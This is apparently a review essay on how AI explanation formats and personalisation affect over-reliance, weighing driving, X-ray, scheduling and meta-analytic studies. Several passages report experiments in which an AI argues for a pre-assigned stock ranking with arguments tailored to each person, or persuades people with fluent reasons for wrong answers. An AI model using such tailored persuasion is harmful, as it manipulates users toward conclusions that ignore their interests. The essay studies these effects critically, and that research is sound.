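| | Driving experiment | X-ray study |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of wrong advice | Always contained a bad reason | Often contained less correct information |
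| What people knew | The researchers taught them the sign of an error | They had medical training but no taught sign |
| Wording of the sentences | Flat statements | The style of radiology reports, with some hedging |
| Checking a sentence | Look for an odd topic | Find the described signs in the image |
| Checking a map | Look for colour on the sky | See whether the marked area fits the finding |

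### Does an error leave a mark?

An explanation can help people catch an error only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. Silva and colleagues ensured this by writing a bad reason for every wrong suggestion. Kayser and colleagues took their explanations from working systems, which did not guarantee a difference, but the radiologists who scored the explanations generally gave much lower scores when the advice was wrong. The explanations in the X-ray study therefore often differed too, but clinicians made better use of the difference in maps than in text.

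Readers can also notice signs of error in the text itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment on answers from language models. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. The clinicians seldom had this clue, because a short sentence about one shadow on a lung leaves little room for a contradiction.

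### Do people know what to look for?

The drivers had learned the sign of an error in words, which made it easier to apply to a sentence than to a map.

Nobody had taught the clinicians to recognize a bad explanation, but they knew where in the chest a disease appears. With a map, they could therefore quickly see whether the AI had reacted to a plausible place. To check a sentence, they had to find the shadow it described and decide what that shadow meant, which is much of the work of reading an X-ray.

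In each experiment, the format that exposed more errors was probably the one that made it easier for people to use what they already knew. This explanation also fits the 2022 quiz experiment, in which participants had not learned any signs of an error and no format significantly changed acceptance. But it was made after the fact, and none of these experiments varied both people's knowledge and the format.

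### Does confident wording hide errors?

Kayser and colleagues suggest that text may have persuaded clinicians because it sounded assertive or human. Their experiment cannot test this because they treated the text's degree of certainty as part of the explanation instead of varying it.

The driving experiment shows that confident wording is not enough to hide an error. The car's bad reasons were worded as firmly as its good ones, yet people rejected wrong advice more often with sentences than with maps. In the experiment comparing neutral, persuasive and propagandistic explanations, more forceful wording did not increase reliance. Tone may matter more to readers who have no other way to judge the advice, but it would then be a secondary cause.

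### Is checking easier than solving?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. For a single decision, the paper considers this more important than whether the explanation faithfully reflects the AI's reasoning.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI reports whether there is a way through and highlights a path. A person can follow the path to see whether it crosses a wall. Without it, they would have to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

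A short calculation shows how cheap checking has to be. Suppose solving a problem takes time S, checking an answer takes time V, and the AI is right with probability p. A person who checks first, and solves the problem only if the answer fails, spends on average

V + (1 − p)S.

Checking the AI's answer saves time only if the checking time, V, is less than pS, where p is the probability that the AI is right and S is the time it takes to solve the problem without it. If a problem takes 60 seconds to solve and the AI is right 70% of the time, checking has to take less than 42 seconds. The calculation assumes that checking never goes wrong, so with real explanations, checking would have to take even less time.

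To support their argument, Fok and Weld compared 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They looked for *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. By their judgement, explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but in those three, people achieved it even when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

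This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, when it is easy to conclude that an explanation that helped must have been easy to verify. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a formal measure of how well a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and reports that improving justifications on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject. A language model that only rewrites its reasons more clearly would therefore not make its errors easier to catch.

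### Applying the argument to each format

**Language explanations.** The explanations in the driving experiment succeed by this standard, because participants could quickly spot a remark about the weather even though they could not work out the best turn themselves. The explanation for the misleading case in the X-ray study, the supposed bleeding into the lung's air sacs, fails because a clinician could probably find some of the signs it describes and still not know that the diagnosis was wrong. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong".

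Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" with a feature map that highlights the sentence naming the town in a trusted biography. The reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that the AI wrongly classifies as positive. The feature map highlights praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so checking them makes the wrong answer seem more convincing.

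**Decision-tree paths.** Fok and Weld do not discuss decision-tree paths, but their argument applies to them. Suppose a town gives parking permits to residents who own a car and have no garage. Following the path through those checks shows whether an applicant should get a permit, because the rule defines the right answer and a clerk can look up each fact. A tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can also show a path of accurate facts about age and past convictions. A judge could confirm every fact and still not know whether the prediction was right, since the outcome also depends on events nobody can foresee.

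An explanation can also let people confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. If the highlighted path in the maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may be another way through. Fok and Weld predict a similar problem when the AI has to choose the nearest of three exits. Showing only the path to the chosen exit would not help much, because a person would still have to measure the paths to the other two. Showing the shortest path to every exit would solve this.

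The later experiment with law-school questions fits their prediction, because the successful explanations commented on every possible answer. But radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, each with a reason, followed wrong advice more often than those who saw a short answer. Comparing five plausible diagnoses is much harder than comparing the lengths of three paths, which anyone can do. Seeing the alternatives may therefore reassure a reader without helping them choose.

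People who can catch every error an AI makes may still not find the right answer themselves. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies only 10% of images correctly but whose explanations always show whether it is right. Someone who can identify 80% of the images alone would reach 82% with the AI, by accepting the 10% it gets right and identifying 80% of the rest. Someone who can identify 50% alone would also catch every error but would reach only 55%.

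Fok and Weld also object to counting every accepted error as over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whoever is more likely to be right, given what is known at the time. This affects the comparison between the two experiments because the drivers could have avoided every error by applying the rule they had learned, while some of the errors the clinicians accepted may have been impossible to detect from the image and the explanation.

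### When people could check but did not

The verification argument assumes that people will check an answer if checking is easy. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, May 2024) gives reason to doubt this. In this question-answering study, 136 people saw questions with answers from the language model BERT or, in some conditions, from other people. Participants believed that an AI had produced everything. They had to decide whether each answer was correct, with the source text, usually about 150 words long, always on the screen.

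Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers. Two groups saw no explanations, and the other groups each saw one type. Some saw highlighted words that either a program or earlier participants had chosen. Others saw text written by ChatGPT, text written by earlier participants, or a sentence taken from the source. The explanations always supported the answer, even when it was wrong.

Overall, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. In one example, the question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlights included the words "posthumously declared". The correct answer was Khagan, which appears earlier in the passage. But the passage also says that he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, so a reader who checked only the highlighted part would have found apparent support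 for the wrong answer.

People who found the explanations more helpful judged fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.26), as did people who reported more satisfaction (−0.25) or more trust in the AI (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues conclude that helpful explanations can lower performance when they support wrong answers. They call this a dilemma because the better an explanation supports an answer, the more harm it may do when the answer is wrong.

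The correlations do not prove that the explanations caused the errors. Someone who fails to notice that an answer is wrong is likely to find its explanation helpful, so the mistake could have caused the high rating. The mix of answers also made trust look harmful. Half of the answers were wrong, and people already accepted nearly all the right ones, so extra trust would mainly lead them to accept more wrong answers.

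A comparison between the groups would be better evidence, but those differences were not significant.

| | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| **First set of questions** | |
| No explanation | 79% |
| Highlights by integrated gradients | 81% |
| Highlights by conservative LRP | 73% |
| Highlights by people | 72% |
| Only the AI's answer highlighted | 72% |
| **Second set of questions** | |
| No explanation | 73% |
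| Text by people | 77% |
| Text by ChatGPT | 68% |
| Sentence from the source | 68% |

In a study by Pafla and colleagues, one group saw words highlighted by integrated gradients, a method of calculating which words influenced the model. This group found its highlights much less helpful than the group with human-chosen highlights did, and spent longer on the questions, but had the highest score. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful highlights made people read more carefully. With only 15 or 16 people in each group, the difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

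The study weakens the verification argument less than it first appears to, because reading 150 words takes less than a minute and an explanation could save little effort. Pafla and colleagues suggest that highlights might be more useful in longer texts. But the results show that people can miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them.

The form of evidence may affect how well people use it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people judged AI answers more efficiently with retrieved source passages or a language model's explanations, and neither lowered their overall accuracy. But people who saw explanations were worse at detecting errors. The paper suggests that passages only help readers gather information, while an explanation also recommends a decision. People who saw explanations also accepted more of the answers that were hard to check, possibly to avoid the effort.

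### Where shift planners looked

Eye tracking can show whether an explanation changes how people check advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital to consider changes to a shift plan. A rule-based program suggested the changes using AI forecasts of staff absences and patients' care needs. Each person saw six suggestions with a short explanatory phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without, in varying order.

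| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on advice and explanations (median share) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Viewing time on the shift plan (median share) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted (average out of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence (average out of 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both shifts in attention were significant, but the differences in acceptance and confidence were not. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanations as a substitute for checking the plan. They compare this to the effect of a placebo explanation.

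That is one possible reading, but the explanations also added text to the advice area. Reading that text would raise the area's share of viewing time and lower the share of everything else, even if people examined the plan just as thoroughly. Average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing times.

Less time on the plan could even mean that people checked it efficiently. If an explanation mentions overstaffing, a manager can go straight to that day's staff numbers instead of searching the whole plan. The researchers would have needed to include suggestions they knew to be bad to find out whether people checked well or carelessly. Without a known right answer, equal acceptance could also hide a change in which suggestions people accepted. Some participants did not notice the explanations, and a study with 16 people could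 have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

The managers and nurses mostly welcomed the explanations. Eleven called them meaningful or useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice, but the group accepted almost the same number of suggestions with explanations as without them.

### What do meta-analyses find?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which makes small average effects easier to detect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose the correct answer in classification tasks. The paper reports results as standardised mean differences, which express the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

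| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations would outscore a random person without them about 52.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% if explanations did nothing. An experiment would need more than 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

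Even that estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with unclear random assignment, but only 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022 covered nine articles. According to Pafla and colleagues, it also found a non-significant difference of 0.07 between explained and unexplained advice.

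Explanations can affect which advice people accept even when their average effect on accuracy is small. In the X-ray study, text explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice without significantly changing overall accuracy. A meta-analysis of total accuracy cannot detect this pattern.

Haag also compared types of explanation and found average effects of 0.11 for feature attribution (which identifies the inputs that mattered), 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals (which describe what would have changed the answer). These did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), but the estimates are so imprecise that the gap between feature attribution and counterfactuals could be as large as about a third of a standard deviation.

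These categories describe the content of an explanation, so they don't distinguish between sentences, maps and trees. Feature attribution, for example, can appear as a heat map, a bar chart or a sentence. Haag also excluded within-subjects designs because of carry-over, which rules out experiments like the driving and X-ray studies that compared formats directly.

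## Should a system choose the format for each person?

There is no good evidence yet that a system should choose the format for each person. In the second driving experiment, a program chose between sentences, feature maps and decision-tree paths for each person, and people did no better than with sentences alone. They accepted wrong advice less often when the program took account of their mistakes than when it followed only their preferences, but that result comes from very few people.

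Silva and colleagues published this experiment in March 2024, in the same paper as the first. Sixty people, with an average age of about 25, guided the same simulated car, which again gave wrong advice about 30% of the time. The format could now change at every junction. The program chose it by one of five strategies:

- follow the person's preferences;
- follow the person's performance;
- balance the two;
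- choose at random;
- or always use sentences.

Everyone began with a training trip and two calibration trips, in which the car rotated through the formats and the program gathered its first data. They then made three trips with the balanced strategy and three with one other strategy, and the researchers counterbalanced the order.

After each junction, people answered yes or no when asked if they would like to see that format again. After each set of three trips, they wrote about how well the car had suited their preferences.

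### From counts to probabilities

For each format, the program keeps two tallies of good and bad interactions. In the performance tally, a turn along the best route is good and any other turn is bad. In the preference tally, "yes" is good and "no" is bad. Both tallies go through the same calculation, which starts with a penalty for each format:

penalty = (bad × total ÷ good) ÷ k

Here k is the number of formats with at least one bad interaction. The result depends on bad interactions because pilot studies had shown that they were rarer and more informative than good ones.

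The program then converts the penalties into probabilities with a function called softmax. It calculates e^(−penalty) for each format and divides each result by the sum of all three, so a format with a lower penalty gets a higher probability.

Suppose someone has used each format ten times and made 1 mistake with language, 4 with maps and 3 with trees. They like maps best, and have said "no" to language 3 times, to maps once and to trees 4 times.

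| | Language | Map | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in ten uses | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistakes × 10 ÷ correct turns | 1.11 | 6.67 | 4.29 |
| Penalty (divided by 3) | 0.37 | 2.22 | 1.43 |
| **Probability from performance** | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| **Probability from preference** | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Balanced, weight of 0.8 on preference | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Balanced, weight of 0.2 on preference | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

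The last two rows are weighted averages of the two rows above them. If λ is the weight on preference, then

balanced probability = λ × preference probability + (1 − λ) × performance probability.

The program recalculates λ at each junction. A neural network estimates which way the person will go, using details such as the positions of the car, the destination and the nearest roadblock. If it estimates an 80% chance that the person will take the right road, λ is 0.8 and this person will probably see a map, their favourite format. If it estimates a 20% chance, λ is 0.2 and they will probably see a sentence, the format with which they make the fewest mistakes.

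### Weak points in the formula

The penalty depends on the number of mistakes as well as the mistake rate, so it lowers the probability of formats the program uses often. Suppose a person has made 4 mistakes in 20 uses of language, and 2 in 10 uses of each of the other two formats. The mistake rate is 20% for every format, but language gets a probability of only 18%, against 41% for each of the others. A format that works well is used more, so it accumulates more mistakes and its probability falls again.

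A single mistake, which could come from a moment of inattention, also has a large effect on the formula's choices. If each format has been used ten times and the only mistake was with a map, the probability of seeing another map drops from 33% to 14%.

The rule for λ can reverse when there are three roads and the network is unsure. If the network's top prediction is the right road at 40%, λ is 0.4. If its top prediction is a wrong road at 40% and the right road has 35%, λ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The person is slightly more likely to choose a wrong road in the second case, but the program gives their preferences more weight. Using the probability of the right road as λ would avoid this.

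None of this makes the strategy useless, but the experiment tested this particular formula, and a better one might have done more for people.

### Results of the four comparisons

The table shows how the balanced strategy did against each alternative. "Extra steps" are those beyond the shortest possible route.

| Compared with | People | Over-reliance | Extra steps | Approval during trips | Preference afterwards |
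|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | Lower (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.15) | No significant difference (p = 0.32) | Higher (p = 0.04) |
| Following preference | 12 | Lower (p = 0.02) | Fewer (p = 0.04) | Lower (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| Following performance | 24 | No significant difference (p = 0.15) | No significant difference (p = 0.31) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | No significant difference (p = 0.96) |
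| Language only | 12 | No significant difference (p = 0.87) | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.21) | No significant difference (p = 0.83) |

People said "yes" more often at the junctions when the program followed their preferences, but afterwards they did not judge that it had suited them better. Silva and colleagues think people cared most about reaching the destination. Some participants kept asking not to see trees and were mostly shown them anyway, but they did not complain that the car ignored their preferences as long as they were making progress.

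If that is right, the format people say they prefer depends on when researchers ask them. A yes-or-no answer at a junction is a reaction to the display, while a judgement after three trips also reflects how the trips went. A system that learns only from the answers at junctions may optimise for something people care little about in the end.

### How much can 12 people show?

With 12 people, a within-subjects comparison has about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. For an 80% chance, the true difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. Silva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and calculated that they would have needed more than 60 people to compare after-trip preferences between balancing and following preference, and more than 240 for the whole study.

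The significant results are also weaker than they look. The paper's figures fit *one-sided* tests, though it doesn't mention using them. These tests look for a difference only in the expected direction and give half the usual p-value when the results go that way. In comparing over-reliance under balancing and under following preference, the paper reports W = 21 and p = 0.01776. A one-sided test produces those values if six of the 12 people over-relied less with balancing and the other six had the same rate under both strategies.

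Doubling the p-values gives the ordinary two-sided results. The reduction in over-reliance compared with following preference stays significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. The p-values rise to about 0.07 for the reduction compared with random choice and for the after-trip preference for balancing over random choice, and to about 0.08 for the difference in extra steps. The result for approval during the trips came from a different test and doesn't change.

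None of the results would remain significant after a strict correction for the 20 tests (five measures for each of four comparisons). The evidence that balancing beats following preference is therefore only suggestive, and the evidence that it beats random choice is weaker.

### Is balancing as good as language alone?

Silva and colleagues' experiment does not support their conclusion that balancing will do no worse than the best single format in a new setting. It also does not support their claim that balancing saves designers from having to run a study to find the best format.

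With only 12 people, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that balancing and language worked equally well. If this comparison also used one-sided tests, they could have shown that balancing was better than language but not that it was worse. The reported statistics suggest that the results slightly favoured language. Over-reliance was slightly lower with language alone, and four people preferred it afterwards, while two preferred balancing. Neither difference would be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, but they give no reason to expect balancing to be better.

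To show that balancing is not worse, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a disadvantage they would tolerate and then rule out anything larger. If they tolerated a disadvantage of 0.4 standard deviations and the strategies were in fact equal, they would need about 40 people for an 80% chance of showing this.

The network that set λ learned from data from the first driving experiment and pilot studies. A designer in a new setting would have to collect similar data, so letting a system choose the format would not save them a study. They could also use that data to compare the formats directly.

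It is also unclear why following preference did badly. Sentences were popular and helpful in the first experiment, so a program that followed preferences should have shown mostly sentences and done well. Perhaps the formula kept making the program switch from the format it used most, or people's answers at the junctions differed from their final rankings. Silva and colleagues don't report how often each strategy showed each format, which would help explain the result.

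The comparison with the performance strategy included 24 people and found no significant difference on any measure, so it doesn't show that the formula needs to include preferences. Afterwards, if the statistics are read the same way, seven people preferred the performance strategy, which ignored their preferences, and two preferred the balanced one.

### A program that knew the right answer

The program always had data on the best turn, which it used to count mistakes and estimate whether one was likely at the next junction. A system in real use lacks information about when its own advice is wrong. If it had that information, it could correct the advice instead of choosing a format that helps people notice the error.

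Silva and colleagues suggest that the right answers could come from an outside source, such as satellite navigation. But a passenger with working satellite navigation would not need the car's advice.

A more realistic system could learn from cases whose outcome becomes known later. A hospital might use biopsy results to work out which format each doctor caught more errors with. That could replace the performance tally, but it would take a long time because each doctor would have to see many wrong suggestions in each format. The system would also still need to estimate the risk of a mistake in a new case, for example from its own uncertainty, and that estimate would be least reliable when the system was confidently wrong.

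### Who benefits from which format?

A system could choose a format from what it knows about each person, such as their expertise, instead of learning from their mistakes. This works only if the best format differs between kinds of people. Suppose experts catch 80% of errors with text and 70% with maps, while novices catch 50% with text and 40% with maps. Experts catch far more errors than novices, but everyone should get text because both groups do better with it.

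The evidence on expertise is contradictory. Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, describe a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which people preferred visual explanations but laypeople performed better with text. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found that text rather than graphs helped people with high expertise understand the system, while format made no difference to non-experts. In the highway experiment, the tree's advantage may have come mainly from people with computing experience. A designer could not derive separate rules for experts and novices from these results.

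Thinking style is more clearly related to how people handle advice, though not to format. Psychologists use *need for cognition* to mean the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people faced an AI's fluent counterarguments on questions about physics, logic and probability. The AI persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in their need for cognition. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054), but a similar effect on changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009). The paper suggests that willingness to think carefully about the argument may protect people more than knowing the subject.

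*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews earlier findings on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. Some systems make people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the advice. People high in need for cognition liked and trusted these designs less than simple explanations, but generally did better at the task than people low in it. So even people who enjoy thinking may not choose these designs.

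There is hardly any evidence on numeracy. The closest measure is familiarity with charts, which Ain and colleagues recorded for 54 people who used a system that recommends videos and articles to students. Everyone saw the reasons for the recommendations both as interactive graphics and as text with the same information. People trusted the system more and were more satisfied when they saw the graphics, largely regardless of their personal characteristics. Ain and colleagues highlight agreeableness, conscientiousness and an intuitive decision style as exceptions, but not familiarity with charts.

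That study measured only perceptions. Its text explanations were also hard to like, because a template had turned word clouds and bar charts into long lists of phrases with percentages. A sentence that gave the main reason might have done better.

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) also relied on ratings. They compared six kinds of explanation across situations such as loan decisions and medical diagnoses, and found that people's ratings varied with their decision style and the situation. All six kinds were text, so the differences concern what an explanation says.

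In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people check an AI that flagged toxic comments and explained its decisions with highlighted words and a bar chart. They then tested how well people understood the system with a quiz scored out of 15. Only age and openness to new ideas were related to the scores. People 20 years older scored about 1.1 points lower, and age and personality together explained about 11% of the variation. Experience with AI made no significant difference, but few participants had much of it.

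Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether older people would have understood more with another format. Nimmo and colleagues do not emphasise what may be their most useful result for the design of adaptive systems, which is that how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation with how well they did on the quiz (0.014). If a program had asked people which explanations they understood and then shown them more of those, it would have had almost no information about which ones they actually understood.

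### Adapting the explanation itself

Besides choosing the format, a system can adapt an explanation's order, tone, detail or arguments to each person, and language models have made this easy. Whether it helps depends heavily on which outcome researchers measure.

In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), 60 people carried out a simulated search and rescue task with an artificial teammate. The teammate adapted its explanations to the person's workload, performance or trust, or varied them at random. Personalised explanations could increase satisfaction and trust but could also lower performance. Tintarev and Masthoff had found a similar pattern in recommender systems, where personalised explanations made people more satisfied with worse decisions.

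Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, reports a more encouraging result from changing only the order of the sentences. The 122 participants had each written about four earlier situations. A program identified which kinds of information each person mentioned, how prominently, and which they mentioned together. It then used these patterns to order six fixed sentences about a new recommendation. Someone who had written mostly about price, and had often linked it to travel, would read about price first and travel second.

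People answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order came from their own profile. They answered 73.0% correctly when a language model that had their profile chose the order, 66.0% when the order came from another person's profile, and 63.9% when it came from the average profile of everyone else.

The condition with another person's profile is especially valuable because it shows that the benefit came from matching the individual. Silva and colleagues had no such condition, so their program may have helped only by avoiding formats that are bad for everyone. They could have tested this by checking whether people did equally well with formats chosen from a stranger's tallies.

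A gain of 20 points from sentence order alone is surprisingly large, so the experiment needs repeating before designers rely on it. Munduku also found no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendations.

Tailored arguments can change decisions without making them better. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI recommended a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. It matched its style to some participants' personalities, fitted its arguments to others' circumstances and values, and did both for some and neither for the rest.

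Matching the style to each person had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. People moved towards that ranking even though they noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced. They did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment expertise seemed easier to sway.

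The task had no right answer, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone over-relied on the AI. But tailoring the reasons made the assigned ranking more persuasive, even though that ranking had nothing to do with the person. If the same happens when advice can be wrong, a system that learns to tailor its reasons will also make its errors more convincing.

Other recent work does not measure decisions. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) presents a system in which a language model adapts the tone, detail and format of explanations to the reader's profile. In its survey, participants guessed which kind of reader each explanation was for, and were right 49.8% of the time in a case study about construction. That was better than chance, but it shows only that people can recognise the tailoring.

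Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations via Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt explanations of lung X-rays to the listener, since a doctor may understand clinical markers that a patient doesn't. Their method learns from comparisons between pairs of explanations and is designed to help the listener understand the model's prediction. That suits a patient who wants to know what the AI concluded. A doctor who has to decide whether the AI is right needs more, because an explanation can communicate a wrong diagnosis clearly.

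A system can instead learn from people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this approach in which 1,277 people judged whether texts came from a person or an AI. The researchers counted correct classifications separately for human and AI texts because explanations from some methods had seemed to favour the answer "human" in a pilot. This bias would help people classify human texts but mislead them about AI texts, and a single accuracy score could hide it. The researchers fitted the explanations to a population, so the experiment tests whether a system can learn from decisions, not whether each person needs their own explanations.

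### Letting people decide for themselves

A simpler alternative is to let people switch formats themselves. They know when they are confused, so the system doesn't have to guess. But they may still pick the format they like over the one that helps them.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studied a related choice, when to show AI support at all. People classified images in one task and dealt with emails in another. Either they asked for support when they wanted it, up to a limit, or a program decided when to show it. In the image task, people agreed with the support more than 90% of the time in both cases. In the email task with the tighter limit, they agreed 96% of the time when they had asked for support and 81% when the program chose when to show it. They also reported less trust in the AI when the program was in control.

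People probably ask for help when they are unsure, and being unsure makes them more likely to accept the answer. Their higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they used the support better. It does suggest that a system's choice of what to show can affect acceptance by taking control away from the user, even if the support is equally good. An experiment on adaptive formats would need a group that chooses its own format, to separate the effect of a well-chosen format from the effect of who chose it.
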